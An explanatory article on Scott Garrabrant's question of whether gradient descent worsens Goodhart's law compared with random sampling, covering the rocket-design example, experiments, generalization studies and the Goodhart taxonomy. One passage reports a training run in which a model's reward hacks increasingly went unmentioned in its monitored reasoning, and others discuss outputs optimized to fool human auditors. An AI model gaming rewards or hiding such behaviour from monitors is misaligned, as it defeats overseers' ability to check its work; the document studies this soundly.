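# "How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?": Scott Garrabrant's question, the answers to it, and Abram Demski's related work

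## What Garrabrant asked, and why

Scott Garrabrant posted the question "How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?" on 2 February 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. He was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. The question concerns anyone who wants one thing but can only measure another. They can raise the measured quantity by trying options at random until one scores well, or by starting from one option and improving it step by step. Garrabrant asked whether the step-by-step method does more damage to what the person actually wants when both methods reach the same score.

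Garrabrant thanked Abram Demski, a colleague at MIRI, and ten other people by name for conversations about the post's ideas over the month before. Garrabrant and Demski had already written "Embedded Agency" together, a long 2018 essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Later in 2019, Demski published "Selection vs Control", which distinguishes kinds of optimization and is therefore relevant to Garrabrant's question.

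### The terms of the question

The true value, V, is what one wants, as a function of the design, plan or model one chooses. For a rocket design x, V(x) might be how well the rocket flies. The proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that one optimizes instead, such as how good the design looks to an engineer reading the drawings. U and V usually agree to some extent, which is why people use U.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true value once somebody optimizes it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, which says that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. The paper uses the name more broadly, for cases where people have optimized a metric so hard that further optimization is useless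 or harmful, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Random sampling means drawing candidates independently from a fixed distribution and keeping one with a high proxy score. In the version called best-of-n, one draws n candidates and keeps the highest scorer. Local search instead improves a single candidate by repeated small changes, and gradient descent is the main example. Here the candidate is a list of numbers, such as the adjustable parameters of a neural network. At each step a computer works out how much a tiny change in each number would alter the score, then nudges all the numbers at once in the direction that alters it fastest. Run downhill, on a measure of error, this is gradient descent. Run uphill on a proxy it is gradient ascent, and one step of it reads

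x_new = x_old + η∇U(x_old),

where ∇U is the direction of steepest increase and η sets the size of the step.

Random sampling uses the proxy only to decide whether to keep a candidate that already exists. Gradient ascent repeatedly uses the proxy's slope to choose the next candidate, so any error in the proxy affects which candidates are produced as well as how they are scored. This difference makes Garrabrant's suspicion plausible but doesn't prove it, because the slope of a decent proxy also carries information about the true value.

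### Optimization pictured as sampling

Garrabrant's question began with his habit of picturing optimization for U as sampling points until one has a large U value, or sampling a batch and taking the best. In this picture, "n bits of optimization" means taking 2^n samples, so 10 bits is 1,024 samples and 20 bits is a little over a million. Bits measure how selective the search is. The best of 1,024 random draws is typically in about the top thousandth of the distribution, and each extra bit doubles the number of draws and roughly halves that fraction.

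Treating optimization as repeated sampling is convenient because it requires knowing only the starting distribution and the number of draws, not how the optimizer works. It also lets us predict the result. Sampling until U passes some threshold produces a typical draw from the part of the distribution above that threshold. If high-scoring draws are mostly good, the result is probably good.

But hardly anyone optimizes anything large by sampling. Nobody builds an image classifier, for example, by drawing millions of parameters at random until a set of them can recognize cats. Garrabrant thought that sampling was probably a poor model of most real optimization, and he wanted to know what the model leaves out. He also allowed that sampling might turn out to be a good model of many other processes, in which case an answer would help explain why, and would suggest how to convert an arbitrary optimization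 process into a number of bits and compare it with others. Either way, he hoped for a better general picture of optimization to reason with, and perhaps a way to measure how much optimization had happened in a system.

His other aim was more practical. Some approaches to AI safety have a machine learn what people value by building a model of people. Garrabrant distrusted these approaches, partly because he guessed that local search against a model of human approval is worse than sampling against human approval itself. If that guess was wrong, he had less reason to distrust them.

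### The rocket example

To show what was at stake he described two ways of designing a rocket with a powerful AI system.

In procedure A, people write specifications, and the system searches for designs that satisfy them. A human then reviews the designs one at a time and stops at the first one they approve. In procedure B, people first build a very accurate model of a human. The system then searches for designs that satisfy the specifications and that the modelled human would approve. A real human reviews the results in the same way as in procedure A.

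Both procedures end with the same inspection, and Garrabrant worries about how much evidence the inspection provides. In an invented example, A yields 1,000 designs, of which 100 would fly. The human approves 90 of those 100 and wrongly approves 45 of the other 900. A design's chance of flying was one in ten before the inspection, and it is two in three among the approved designs. The human's approval is strong evidence because the search wasn't aimed at getting it.

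Under B, the system has aimed at human approval. If the model is accurate and the search thorough, the human will approve nearly every design, sound or unsound, so approval hardly changes the odds that a design is sound. B's designs may well fly more often than A's, because designs that look good are somewhat more likely to be good, but nobody can find that out by asking the human. Garrabrant compared human approval to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can later measure how well a model does. He wanted to save approval for that kind of check, but procedure B trains on it.

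Garrabrant distinguished two ways B can fail. The search may exploit flaws in the model, producing designs that the modelled human would approve but the real human would not. He called this the more benign failure. The real human at the end of the procedure will reject such a design. The search may instead exploit flaws in human judgement itself. The real human then approves the design too, and no later step can catch the fault before launch.

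Garrabrant's intuition was that approval is a good proxy for value among sampled plans, even when many are sampled, but a bad one among plans optimized by local search. Adversarial examples added to the worry. These are inputs, typically images, altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them badly wrong, and they are often made by following the classifier's own gradient. Ordinary photographs seldom contain such alterations by chance, which is roughly the contrast he had in mind.

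Garrabrant was unsure of all this. Procedure A also selects for approval, since the human keeps looking until a design passes. If the human rejects a million designs before approving one, that is 20 bits of selection for looking good. He conceded that he might be failing to imagine how many designs A would need, and therefore how unsafe A is.

### The independent audit

Ramana Kumar, another of the eleven people Garrabrant thanked, wrote *Thoughts on Human Models* with him later the same month. They made a wider case for caution about AI systems that model people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge, such as approval after a limited look, and they group every human model with the procedures.

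Their example is an AI system that designs a mass transit system for a new city. It works in a sandbox on made-up city data and presents arguments and metrics in favour of its designs, which look reasonable. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far to trust the designs depends on whether the system modelled humans while producing them. If it did not, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it did, the designs will suit both the city and the judges in many ways, but where a design could not suit both, one has to suspect that it suits the judges. In their terms, modelling humans raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit (how much one can infer about either from the other), so the audit is less independent. Teaching to the test has the same problem. An exam mark is informative if the student studied the material, but if the student studied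 past exams, the mark is weaker evidence of knowing the material the higher it is.

Besides the audit, they argue that a bug could do more harm in a system that has information about human preferences than in one that lacks it. Their toy example is an objective with its sign flipped, which would be less bad if the objective were puzzle solving than if it were anything close to what people care about. A good psychological model of people is also most of what a system would need to manipulate them.

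*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges considerable difficulties in doing without human models. It is hard to specify a useful task fully without drawing on human judgement. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system, necessarily involve people, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. Systems with human models may also be more capable. The main counterargument, which Garrabrant discussed with the researcher Rohin Shah in 2021, is that keeping a system ignorant of people also rules out human oversight of its reasoning, because the system would learn about its overseers as it worked to satisfy them. That oversight might add a great deal of safety. Kumar and Garrabrant did not think their own arguments decisive, but they wanted more engineering work on systems without human models, which almost nobody was doing in 2019.

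Common practice has since moved closer to procedure B. Language model developers routinely train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, and then optimize the language model to score highly on it.

In a recent case, training made a check less useful. The check was a model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the reasoning itself. Terms to do with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about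 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop. The case supports Garrabrant's point about using up a check, but it leaves open his question about gradient descent and sampling because Google did not set out to compare them.

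### Objections to the example

One commenter found procedure A unrealistic. If the first few designs failed to win approval, a real user would stop sampling, conclude that the specifications were wrong or incomplete, look at what the system had produced, revise and try again. The commenter thought this version of A was obviously safer than B and much less likely to produce something unintended, such as a design that carries a message to the user. The commenter therefore felt that the example did little to explain why anyone should study the general question.

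*Thoughts on Human Models* contains a possible reply, though Kumar and Garrabrant did not offer it as one. Each time people reject an output and rework the system, they make the whole process slightly more likely to produce outputs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization and consider it weaker than optimization inside the system's own search, because it happens less often. On that view, the commenter's ranking of A above B still holds, but revising the specifications also reduces the human's independence somewhat.

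Another commenter doubted that the danger had much to do with gradient descent. One can construct a problem in which most solutions are safe but climbing from any of them leads to higher-scoring, unsafe ones, so that local search does worse, but it is just as easy to construct a problem in which local search has no such disadvantage. The commenter's example was a robot whose only possible mishap is breaking a vase, where breaking the vase allows a higher score. The commenter asked whether Garrabrant thought real problems tend to be of the first kind. The post had already partly answered this. Garrabrant expected the answer to depend heavily on how the problem is set up, and he wanted to understand which choices matter and why more than he wanted a yes or no. That is a fair defence of the question, but his fear about human approval still rests on an intuition about which kind of problem human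 approval is.

The example also changes the wrong thing. As a further commenter pointed out, one could run either procedure by random sampling or by local search. A and B differ in what the system optimizes, while the title of the post asks about how. This commenter saw the case against B in terms of two proxies. The specifications are one and the human's approval is the other, both are flawed, and the hope in A is that designs which pass both are better than designs which pass either. B gives that up by optimizing approval directly. (The commenter described B as optimizing approval alone, which overstates it, since in Garrabrant's version the specifications still count.)

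One commenter proposed an option in between. The system would generate designs from the specifications, as in A, and a learned model of human approval would then filter them without guiding the search that produced them. Only designs that scored above a high threshold would reach a human. The same commenter noted that specifications are strong evidence of what people will approve of, so even A is not fully independent of human approval.

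That commenter shared Garrabrant's intuition about local search but thought the reason was that local search is the stronger optimizer. Sampling would stop at a plan that humans barely approve of, while local search would continue to one with very high approval, and the higher score might account for all of the extra danger. The rocket example cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Garrabrant's proposed experiment is meant to distinguish them by comparing the true value of points from the two methods only where their proxy scores are the same.

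## Comparing the two methods at the same proxy score

Garrabrant proposed an experiment in five steps, or rather a family of experiments, because every step leaves choices open.

1. Choose a true value V that assigns a number to every point x. It can be an explicit formula or a neural network.
2. Make a proxy U, either by adding a random noise function to V or by training a network to imitate V.
3. Fix a starting distribution μ, such as the normal distribution. Drawing points from μ is the random sampling.
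4. Define another distribution, μ̂, by drawing a point from μ and then improving it by local search on U. The search could take k steps of gradient ascent, or it could try k more points close to the first and keep the highest scorer.
5. From each distribution, keep only the points whose proxy scores lie in a narrow, high band, and compare their true values.

The quantity to compare is

E[V(x) | U(x) ∈ (y, y + ε)],

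the average true value of points whose proxy score lies between y and y + ε. One computes it once for points from μ and once for points from μ̂. If it is lower for μ̂, local search has respected the true value less than random sampling did.

Comparing designs within the band removes the effect of local search's higher scores, so any remaining difference comes from how each method reached its score. But this comparison doesn't show which method to use. Local search could do worse at every proxy score and still produce the better design, if it reaches scores that sampling would need an astronomical number of draws to match.

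### Why best-of-n makes no difference

Suppose someone draws n candidates independently from μ and picks one by a rule that looks only at their proxy scores. Best-of-n is such a rule. The chance that a particular candidate lands at x and then wins is

μ(x) · s(U(x)),

where s(u) is the chance that a candidate with score u wins, averaged over what the other candidates might score. Now look only at points with one score, u. The factor s(u) is the same for all of them, so it cancels when we turn these chances into a distribution. Among winners with score u, the points are spread exactly as they are among ordinary random draws with score u, and so their average true value is the same too, whatever n is.

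If a third of all designs that score 0.9 would fly, then a winner that scores 0.9 has a one-in-three chance of flying, whether it beat ten rivals or ten million. More draws only change which scores tend to win. That can still do damage, because designs with extreme scores may be worse on average than designs with moderate ones, but the damage is already there in the relation between U and V under μ. (With a band of some width the result is only approximate, since best-of-n favours the top of the band.)

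This argument doesn't apply to gradient ascent, which moves candidates according to the slope of U, because the slope differs between points with the same score. It also doesn't apply to searching among close neighbours, because they cluster around one starting point and are not independent draws from μ. So if local search and sampling differ at equal U, the cause must be locality or the use of gradients.

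### The experiment by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote code for the experiment while at a workshop with Garrabrant, and Hubinger posted the results as an answer.

Their true value was a small neural network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. It took ten inputs between 0 and 1 and returned a number between 0 and 1. They first left its parameters at random values, but the resulting networks were very smooth and similar to each other, and a proxy learned them too easily. So they made the network more variable by training it for 5,000 steps of gradient descent on 1,023 random data points. The proxy was a network of the same shape, trained for 1,000 steps to reproduce the true value at 50 random points, which is a small sample in ten dimensions.

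For random sampling, they drew 1,000,000 points uniformly. For local search, they took the same points and moved each by 50 gradient steps on the proxy. All three procedures used a step size of 0.1. They grouped both sets by proxy score into buckets of radius 0.01, and in each bucket subtracted the average true value of the random points from that of the optimized points. They called this difference the Goodhart error and averaged it over ten repetitions of the whole procedure.

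The Goodhart error was fairly consistently negative. At the same proxy score, points found by climbing the proxy were worse than points found by chance, as Garrabrant had suspected.

They then changed only the proxy's training, so that its gradient, rather than its value, matched that of the true function at the sampled points. This reversed the earlier result, and the optimized points were now better than random points with the same proxy score. Hubinger's answer calls this an alternative μ̂, meaning a different search distribution, but it describes a change in how they trained U, and the search was the same in both runs. The reversal therefore shows that the answer to Garrabrant's question depends on which properties of the true function the proxy matches.

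They also checked the method in two ways. First, they compared the two sets' average proxy scores within each bucket, since a consistent difference would bias the comparison. Large buckets produced a significant discrepancy, but at the final bucket size it was between 0 and 0.01, which they considered negligible. Second, they replaced the gradient steps with best-of-100, which by the argument above should give the same results as plain sampling, and it did.

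The experiment is limited because it uses toy functions and because its proxy, unlike a model of human approval, has the same architecture as the function it imitates. Hubinger gave the results only as plots, without numbers for the size of the effect or its spread over the ten repetitions, so it is hard to judge whether a bucket discrepancy of up to 0.01 is negligible. He also didn't say whether points could leave the region between 0 and 1 as they climbed. If many did, part of the first result may reflect the proxy's errors where it had no training data.

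David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the 2018 paper about variants of Goodhart's law, briefly tried something similar with random polynomials but couldn't work out how to say anything useful with it. He was unsure whether the approach was at fault or he had moved on to more fruitful work. He admitted that he wanted to blame the approach and that this was motivated reasoning.

### Why matching gradients might reverse the result

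Suppose random points that score 0.2 higher on the proxy are, on average, 0.1 better in true value. A climb that raises a typical point's score by 0.2 must then raise its true value by 0.1 to match random sampling. If the proxy's slope points in a poor direction, the climb may gain only 0.03 in true value, and local search does worse than random sampling, but it does better if the slope is nearly right, because the climb then gains nearly the full 0.2. Training on values at 50 points leaves the slope between those points loosely determined, while training on gradients determines it closely where the climb begins.

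Later work on offline black-box optimization supports the idea that the slope is what matters. Engineers in this field have a fixed set of past measurements, such as measurements of materials or molecules, and cannot run new experiments during the search. They train a model, called a surrogate, on the measurements and look for designs with high predicted performance, usually by gradient ascent. The surrogate is a proxy in Garrabrant's sense. According to *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026), gradient ascent tends to get stuck in local optima or to exploit regions where the surrogate overestimates performance. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) adds that differentiable surrogates have misaligned gradients when data are scarce. Both descriptions fit Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's first proxy.

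Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, proved a bound on the quality of the final design that depends on how closely the surrogate's gradients match the true function's. They also built a training method based on gradient matching, which improved on earlier approaches in several real-world benchmarks. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) gives a simple reason to care more about gradients than values: adding a constant to a function makes all its values wrong without moving its best point.

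Their bound concerns the quality of the design at the end of the search, and they did not compare climbing with sampling at equal scores. The reversal is therefore unsurprising given the bound, but does not follow from it. Part of the reason the gradient-trained proxy did better may simply be that it had more training data. A gradient in ten dimensions is ten numbers, so if both proxies trained on 50 points, the gradient-trained one learned from 500 numbers and the other from 50.

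Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen could compute the true gradient because their true value was a network, but nobody can do that for the quality of a rocket. Hoang and colleagues instead estimate gradients from the differences between designs that have already been measured, which still requires enough measurements of similar enough designs.

### Kosoy's special case: training error and new data

Vanessa Kosoy answered the question for one important case, in which x is a network's parameters rather than its input. The proxy U is the network's error on its training data, and the true value V is its error on new data. Lower is better for both, so the search minimizes U. Kosoy thought the case instructive for AI safety because a machine might learn human values from a limited set of examples. In many of the failures people have imagined, human values match some other function, such as human approval,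 on those examples but not elsewhere.

Statistical learning theory studies when error on training data is a reliable guide to error on new data. Its classical answer uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. If that number is small compared with the amount of data, no model in the family can fit the data well by luck, however the model was found. Where this guarantee applies, the two methods in Garrabrant's question can differ little in error on new data if they reach the same training error.

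It doesn't apply to neural networks because, as Kosoy pointed out, their VC dimension is far too large to explain how little data they need. In theory, finding the network with the lowest training error is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent does well enough. Kosoy thought a 2018 result by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang on three-layer networks could resolve both puzzles. They proved that a fairly realistic form of gradient descent learns any function that a somewhat smaller and smoother network could express. The large network is then only a means of learning something simpler, so its capacity is no longer a problem. Kosoy hoped that the result would extend to any number of layers, and that people would then work out which functions the simpler class contains.

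This explains how gradient descent could keep training error reliable as a proxy. Kosoy's answer left open whether random sampling would do so equally well, but other researchers have since tested this directly.

### Gradient descent against randomly drawn networks

These studies apply Garrabrant's comparison to networks with zero training error. One network is found by guess and check, which means drawing parameters at random until they fit all the training data. Its accuracy on new data is then compared with that of a network trained by gradient descent. Most of the studies use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step. If guess and check does about as well, the volume hypothesis may explain why. This is the hypothesis that, among all parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more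 of the parameter space than those that don't.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) found that gradient descent and random sampling gave very similar results. They trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, and recorded how each network labelled 100 test images. There are about 10^30 ways to label those images, yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. However, sampling random networks until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they estimated the random-sampling results with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks.

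*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used actual random guessing to find networks, which limited the experiments to very small training sets. The paper reported that these networks and those found by pattern search, a local search that uses no gradients, were both about as accurate on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

A poor choice of starting parameters explains much of that tie. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting parameters, gradient descent classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guess and check 82.8%. Those parameters were so large that the slope nearly vanished once a network fitted the data, which effectively stopped training. With standard starting parameters, gradient descent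 reached 96.3%, while guess and check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer of such a network doesn't alter its classifications.

This is arguably no longer an equal-proxy comparison, because gradient descent minimizes a smoother loss instead of the count of training errors, and can keep lowering that loss after the count reaches zero. Peleg and Hein partly addressed this by stopping gradient descent after a single pass through the data, when its losses (rescaled so that larger parameters alone could not lower them) were comparable to those of the random networks. At the same loss, its networks were still more accurate on new images. They also started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted the data, and it improved nearly all of them. In this setting, local search on the proxy achieves a higher true value than sampling does, which is the opposite of what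 Garrabrant feared for human approval.

Gradient descent's advantage over guess and check depends on the network's width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helped gradient descent but had little effect on guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved a sharper version for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a matrix with a simple structure (low rank) from a limited number of measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. As these factors grow wider, a random product becomes more like a matrix of independent random entries. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix, so guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw. Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix in at least one such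 case. Greater depth can help guess and check, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one, the simplest possible structure. If the true matrix also has rank one, the chance that guess and check fails shrinks in proportion to one over the depth.

This was the first proof that gradient descent can beat guess and check, but it doesn't refute Mingard and colleagues, who also worked with wide networks. In the matrix problem, the columns behave like a network's outputs for unrelated inputs, but images of digits resemble each other, so fitting some of them probably constrains the labels of others.

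The amount of data also matters. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At the same low training loss, the most common kind of network generally matched or beat the test performance of networks trained by gradient descent, although less clearly when the networks were wide. This contradicts Peleg and Hein's result, but they used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used far more.

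*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines the sizes in between. It uses networks whose parameters are all +1 or −1, and a sampling algorithm from statistical physics that can estimate the volume of very rare kinds of network without relying on luck to find them. The table gives the results for the simplest of three architectures (about 76,000 parameters) on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each figure shows how accurately networks that fit all their training data classify new images.

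| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies, but for a deeper network on MNIST it widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Gradient descent stayed at least five points ahead in every setting tested, so the idea that the gap eventually closes is an extrapolation, based on networks with a very unusual kind of parameter.

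*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) gives some theoretical reason to believe it. The paper considers a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data, then the random network's error on new data is at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds because the small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways. A few parameters switch off the surplus neurons, and most of the others can then take any value. In networks that fit the data by accident, the parameters can't vary this freely, and with enough data these networks occupy a negligible volume of parameter space by comparison. The bound is informative only when n is much larger than wdWD, and it gets worse as the network gets wider, which agrees with the other findings on data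 and width. Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic, and chose it to isolate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's.

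## Which errors in the proxy each method finds

If a proxy is never wrong by more than a small amount ε, the design with the highest proxy score has a true value within 2ε of the best possible, because the proxy underrates the best design by at most ε and overrates the winner by at most ε. Optimizing the proxy can do serious harm only if the proxy has large errors and the search reaches them. Random sampling finds errors that are common among random draws, while local search finds errors that lie uphill from its starting points. Much of the disagreement among the answers to Garrabrant's question comes from different assumptions about the kind of error the proxy has.

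### The four types of Goodhart effect

Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which became the basis of his paper with Manheim, sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four types. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of their essay, used the same four types to discuss delegation. An agent that can't achieve its goals alone may build a successor, or a machine, more capable than itself. The agent can't state exactly what it wants, and the successor may optimize the stated goal far harder than the agent could, which magnifies any small mistake in the statement. The agent also can't check all the work, because it delegated to avoid doing that work itself. Demski and Garrabrant count an agent's future self as a successor too, so they see the problem as wider than people handing goals to AI systems.

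Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the true value correlate imperfectly. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone will probably get a better team than one who drafts at random. But the team will probably be worse than the players' heights suggest, because selecting for height also selects for cases where height is misleading.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the true value, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the true value. For example, umbrella use is correlated with rain, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

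Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range where the proxy was seen to correlate with the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends, as when aspiring players lie about their height. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the search itself can produce this agent. A large enough search space contains candidates that amount to adversarial strategies, and the search can select one because it scores well.

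They expect the types to appear roughly in this order as optimization gets stronger, so someone who has dealt with regressional Goodhart has little reason to feel safe from the others.

Causal Goodhart is the type most relevant to the difference between sampling and local search. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, it doesn't occur if one only samples options and chooses among them by proxy score, because choosing an option doesn't change it. Local search changes the option, and may do so without improving its true value. For example, a coach who picks tall players from a crowd gets whatever ability usually comes with height, but raising the team's measured height with thicker soles adds no ability.

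### Quantilization

Extremal Goodhart is hard to anticipate because the proxy may work well until the search reaches unfamiliar options. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any judge could foresee the faults in proposals optimized to look good to that judge, and they are certain that a human couldn't. This is the situation in procedure B of the rocket example.

One response is to limit the optimization, as in quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the designs that competent engineers might draw, ranks them by proxy score, and picks one at random from the top fraction f. We don't need to know which options the proxy misjudges, as long as its average error over the whole distribution is at most c. The proxy then overestimates the chosen option by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all of the error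 sits in the top fraction, where the average error is 1/f times as large. If c is 0.01 points, the average overestimate is at most 1 point when f is 1/100 and at most 0.1 points when f is 1/10.

Quantilization is random sampling with a limit on how strongly it optimizes, and its bound on the chance of picking a bad design depends on sampling from the trusted distribution. If one in a million designs in that distribution is bad, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. Gradient ascent has no such bound, because it could end at the bad design from every starting point.

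Demski and Garrabrant see several weaknesses in quantilization. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to estimate c. Lowering f seems to improve results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. And an agent that quantilizes has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize.

### Steep errors and gentle ones

John Maxwell's answer to Garrabrant was that the result depends almost entirely on the shapes of the true value and the error. Maxwell wrote the proxy as U = V + W, where W is the error. For gradient ascent to work at all, W must be a smooth landscape of its own and not fresh noise at every point. The slopes then add up in the same way as the heights, and if the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated,

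cov(∇U, ∇V) = cov(∇V, ∇V) + cov(∇W, ∇V) = cov(∇V, ∇V),

which is positive unless V is a constant slope or flat. So even when the error is much steeper than the true value, following the proxy's slope tends to improve the true value, if slowly.

For the equal-proxy comparison, assume that V and W are independent and normally distributed, and that how steep each is at a point doesn't depend on how high it is there. When a short climb raises U, the true value's share of the gain equals its share of the squared steepness. Among random points, its share of any difference in U equals its share of the variance in height. Suppose V and W vary equally in height, but W is three times as steep. A climb that raises U by 1 then raises V by only 0.1 on average, while random points with a U 1 higher have a V 0.5 higher on average, so local search does worse. If W is a third as steep as V, the climb raises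 V by 0.9 and local search does better. This fits the experiment by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen, in which training the proxy to match slopes reversed the result.

Maxwell was more optimistic about gradient ascent when comparing the best few points from each method instead of points in the same band. He expected the gradient-ascent group to be better on average because the very highest proxy scores tend to occur where both the error and the true value are high. If the true value rises steadily in one direction and the error consists of scattered spikes, a climb that could end on either of two spikes is more likely to end on the one where the true value is higher.

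He said this holds only if the error is about the same size everywhere. A learned proxy usually has larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so the top scorers might be unfamiliar inputs with big errors, which is extremal Goodhart. For human approval, Maxwell thought one would have to ask where approval differs from value, and he didn't have an answer.

### Broad and narrow basins

Maxwell also wrote that local search does badly if the error has many narrow spikes with broad bases. Random sampling rarely lands on a tip, but local search starts somewhere on a base and climbs to the tip.

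Local search can do better or worse than random sampling depending on the size of each peak's basin, the set of designs that lead uphill to it. In an invented example, there are 25 equally likely designs, and two of them are peaks with a proxy score of 9. The real peak has a true value of 8 and the false one a true value of 1. Random draws that score 9 are equally likely to be either peak, so their true values average 4.5. If 5 of the 25 designs lead to the real peak and 20 to the false one (counting each peak as leading to itself), local search averages (5 × 8 + 20 × 1)/25 = 2.4, much worse than sampling. If the basin sizes are swapped, it averages 6.6.

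The commenter who treated the specifications and human approval as two proxies thought that real rockets resemble the swapped version. The commenter compared local search to water running downhill in the United States. Water from a random starting point is far more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because a huge area drains into the Mississippi. On this view, working rockets have many almost-working neighbours that lead to them, while a rocket that spells out a message to the experimenter is an oddity that a small change would spoil. Local search should then be the safer way to carry out procedure B, the opposite of Garrabrant's guess.

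The first half of this argument is plausible if approval rises as a design gets closer to working. The second half depends on choosing a fragile kind of deception as the example. A weak design can also gain approval by gradually being made to look tidier or more familiar, so the basin for that kind of deception could be very broad. Adversarial examples are also a bad sign, because researchers can make one from almost any photograph, which means false peaks can be reached from nearly every starting point. Human judgement may not have the same weakness. The answer depends on the sizes of the basins of human approval, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

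### Trade-offs in the nail factory

John Wentworth, another respondent, agreed with Maxwell that maximizing a true value plus unrelated error does no harm, and concluded that random functions were the wrong place to look for Goodhart's law. He argued that the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet if nobody knows anything useful about the error.

That is true only if the error meets some condition. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option that scores 8 almost certainly has a true value of −2, while one that scores −7 has a true value of 3, so the option with the lower score is better. Someone who knows how the error works can correct for it and choose well. Wentworth's main point still holds, since the options with the very highest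 scores in this example are still good.

Wentworth wanted a model in which optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. In *Constructing Goodhart* (Wentworth, 2019), a post that followed his answer, he built one from the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails and so made tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to run, because in this model machines affect value only through the number. It is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails by making each one smaller. In general, a proxy is safe if the factory's decisions affect the final value only through it, and risky if they also affect that value through other factors.

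Parallel paths alone don't cause harm. If the factory starts with a random mould, the mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and making more nails may improve their size as well. Wentworth explained the harm by arguing that real organizations have usually made the easy improvements already, which puts them at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. A factory at that point can only make more nails by making their size or strength worse. The push for more nails may still help overall at first, if the factory had been making too few out of perfectionism, but it does harm once it goes past the best balance.

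A commenter illustrated the idea with two numbers. Someone wants x + y to be large but can measure only x, and x² + y² can't exceed 2. Well below that limit, x can rise without y falling, so the total rises too. The best point is x = y = 1, where the total is 2. Raising x to its maximum of about 1.41 forces y down to 0, so the total falls to about 1.41.

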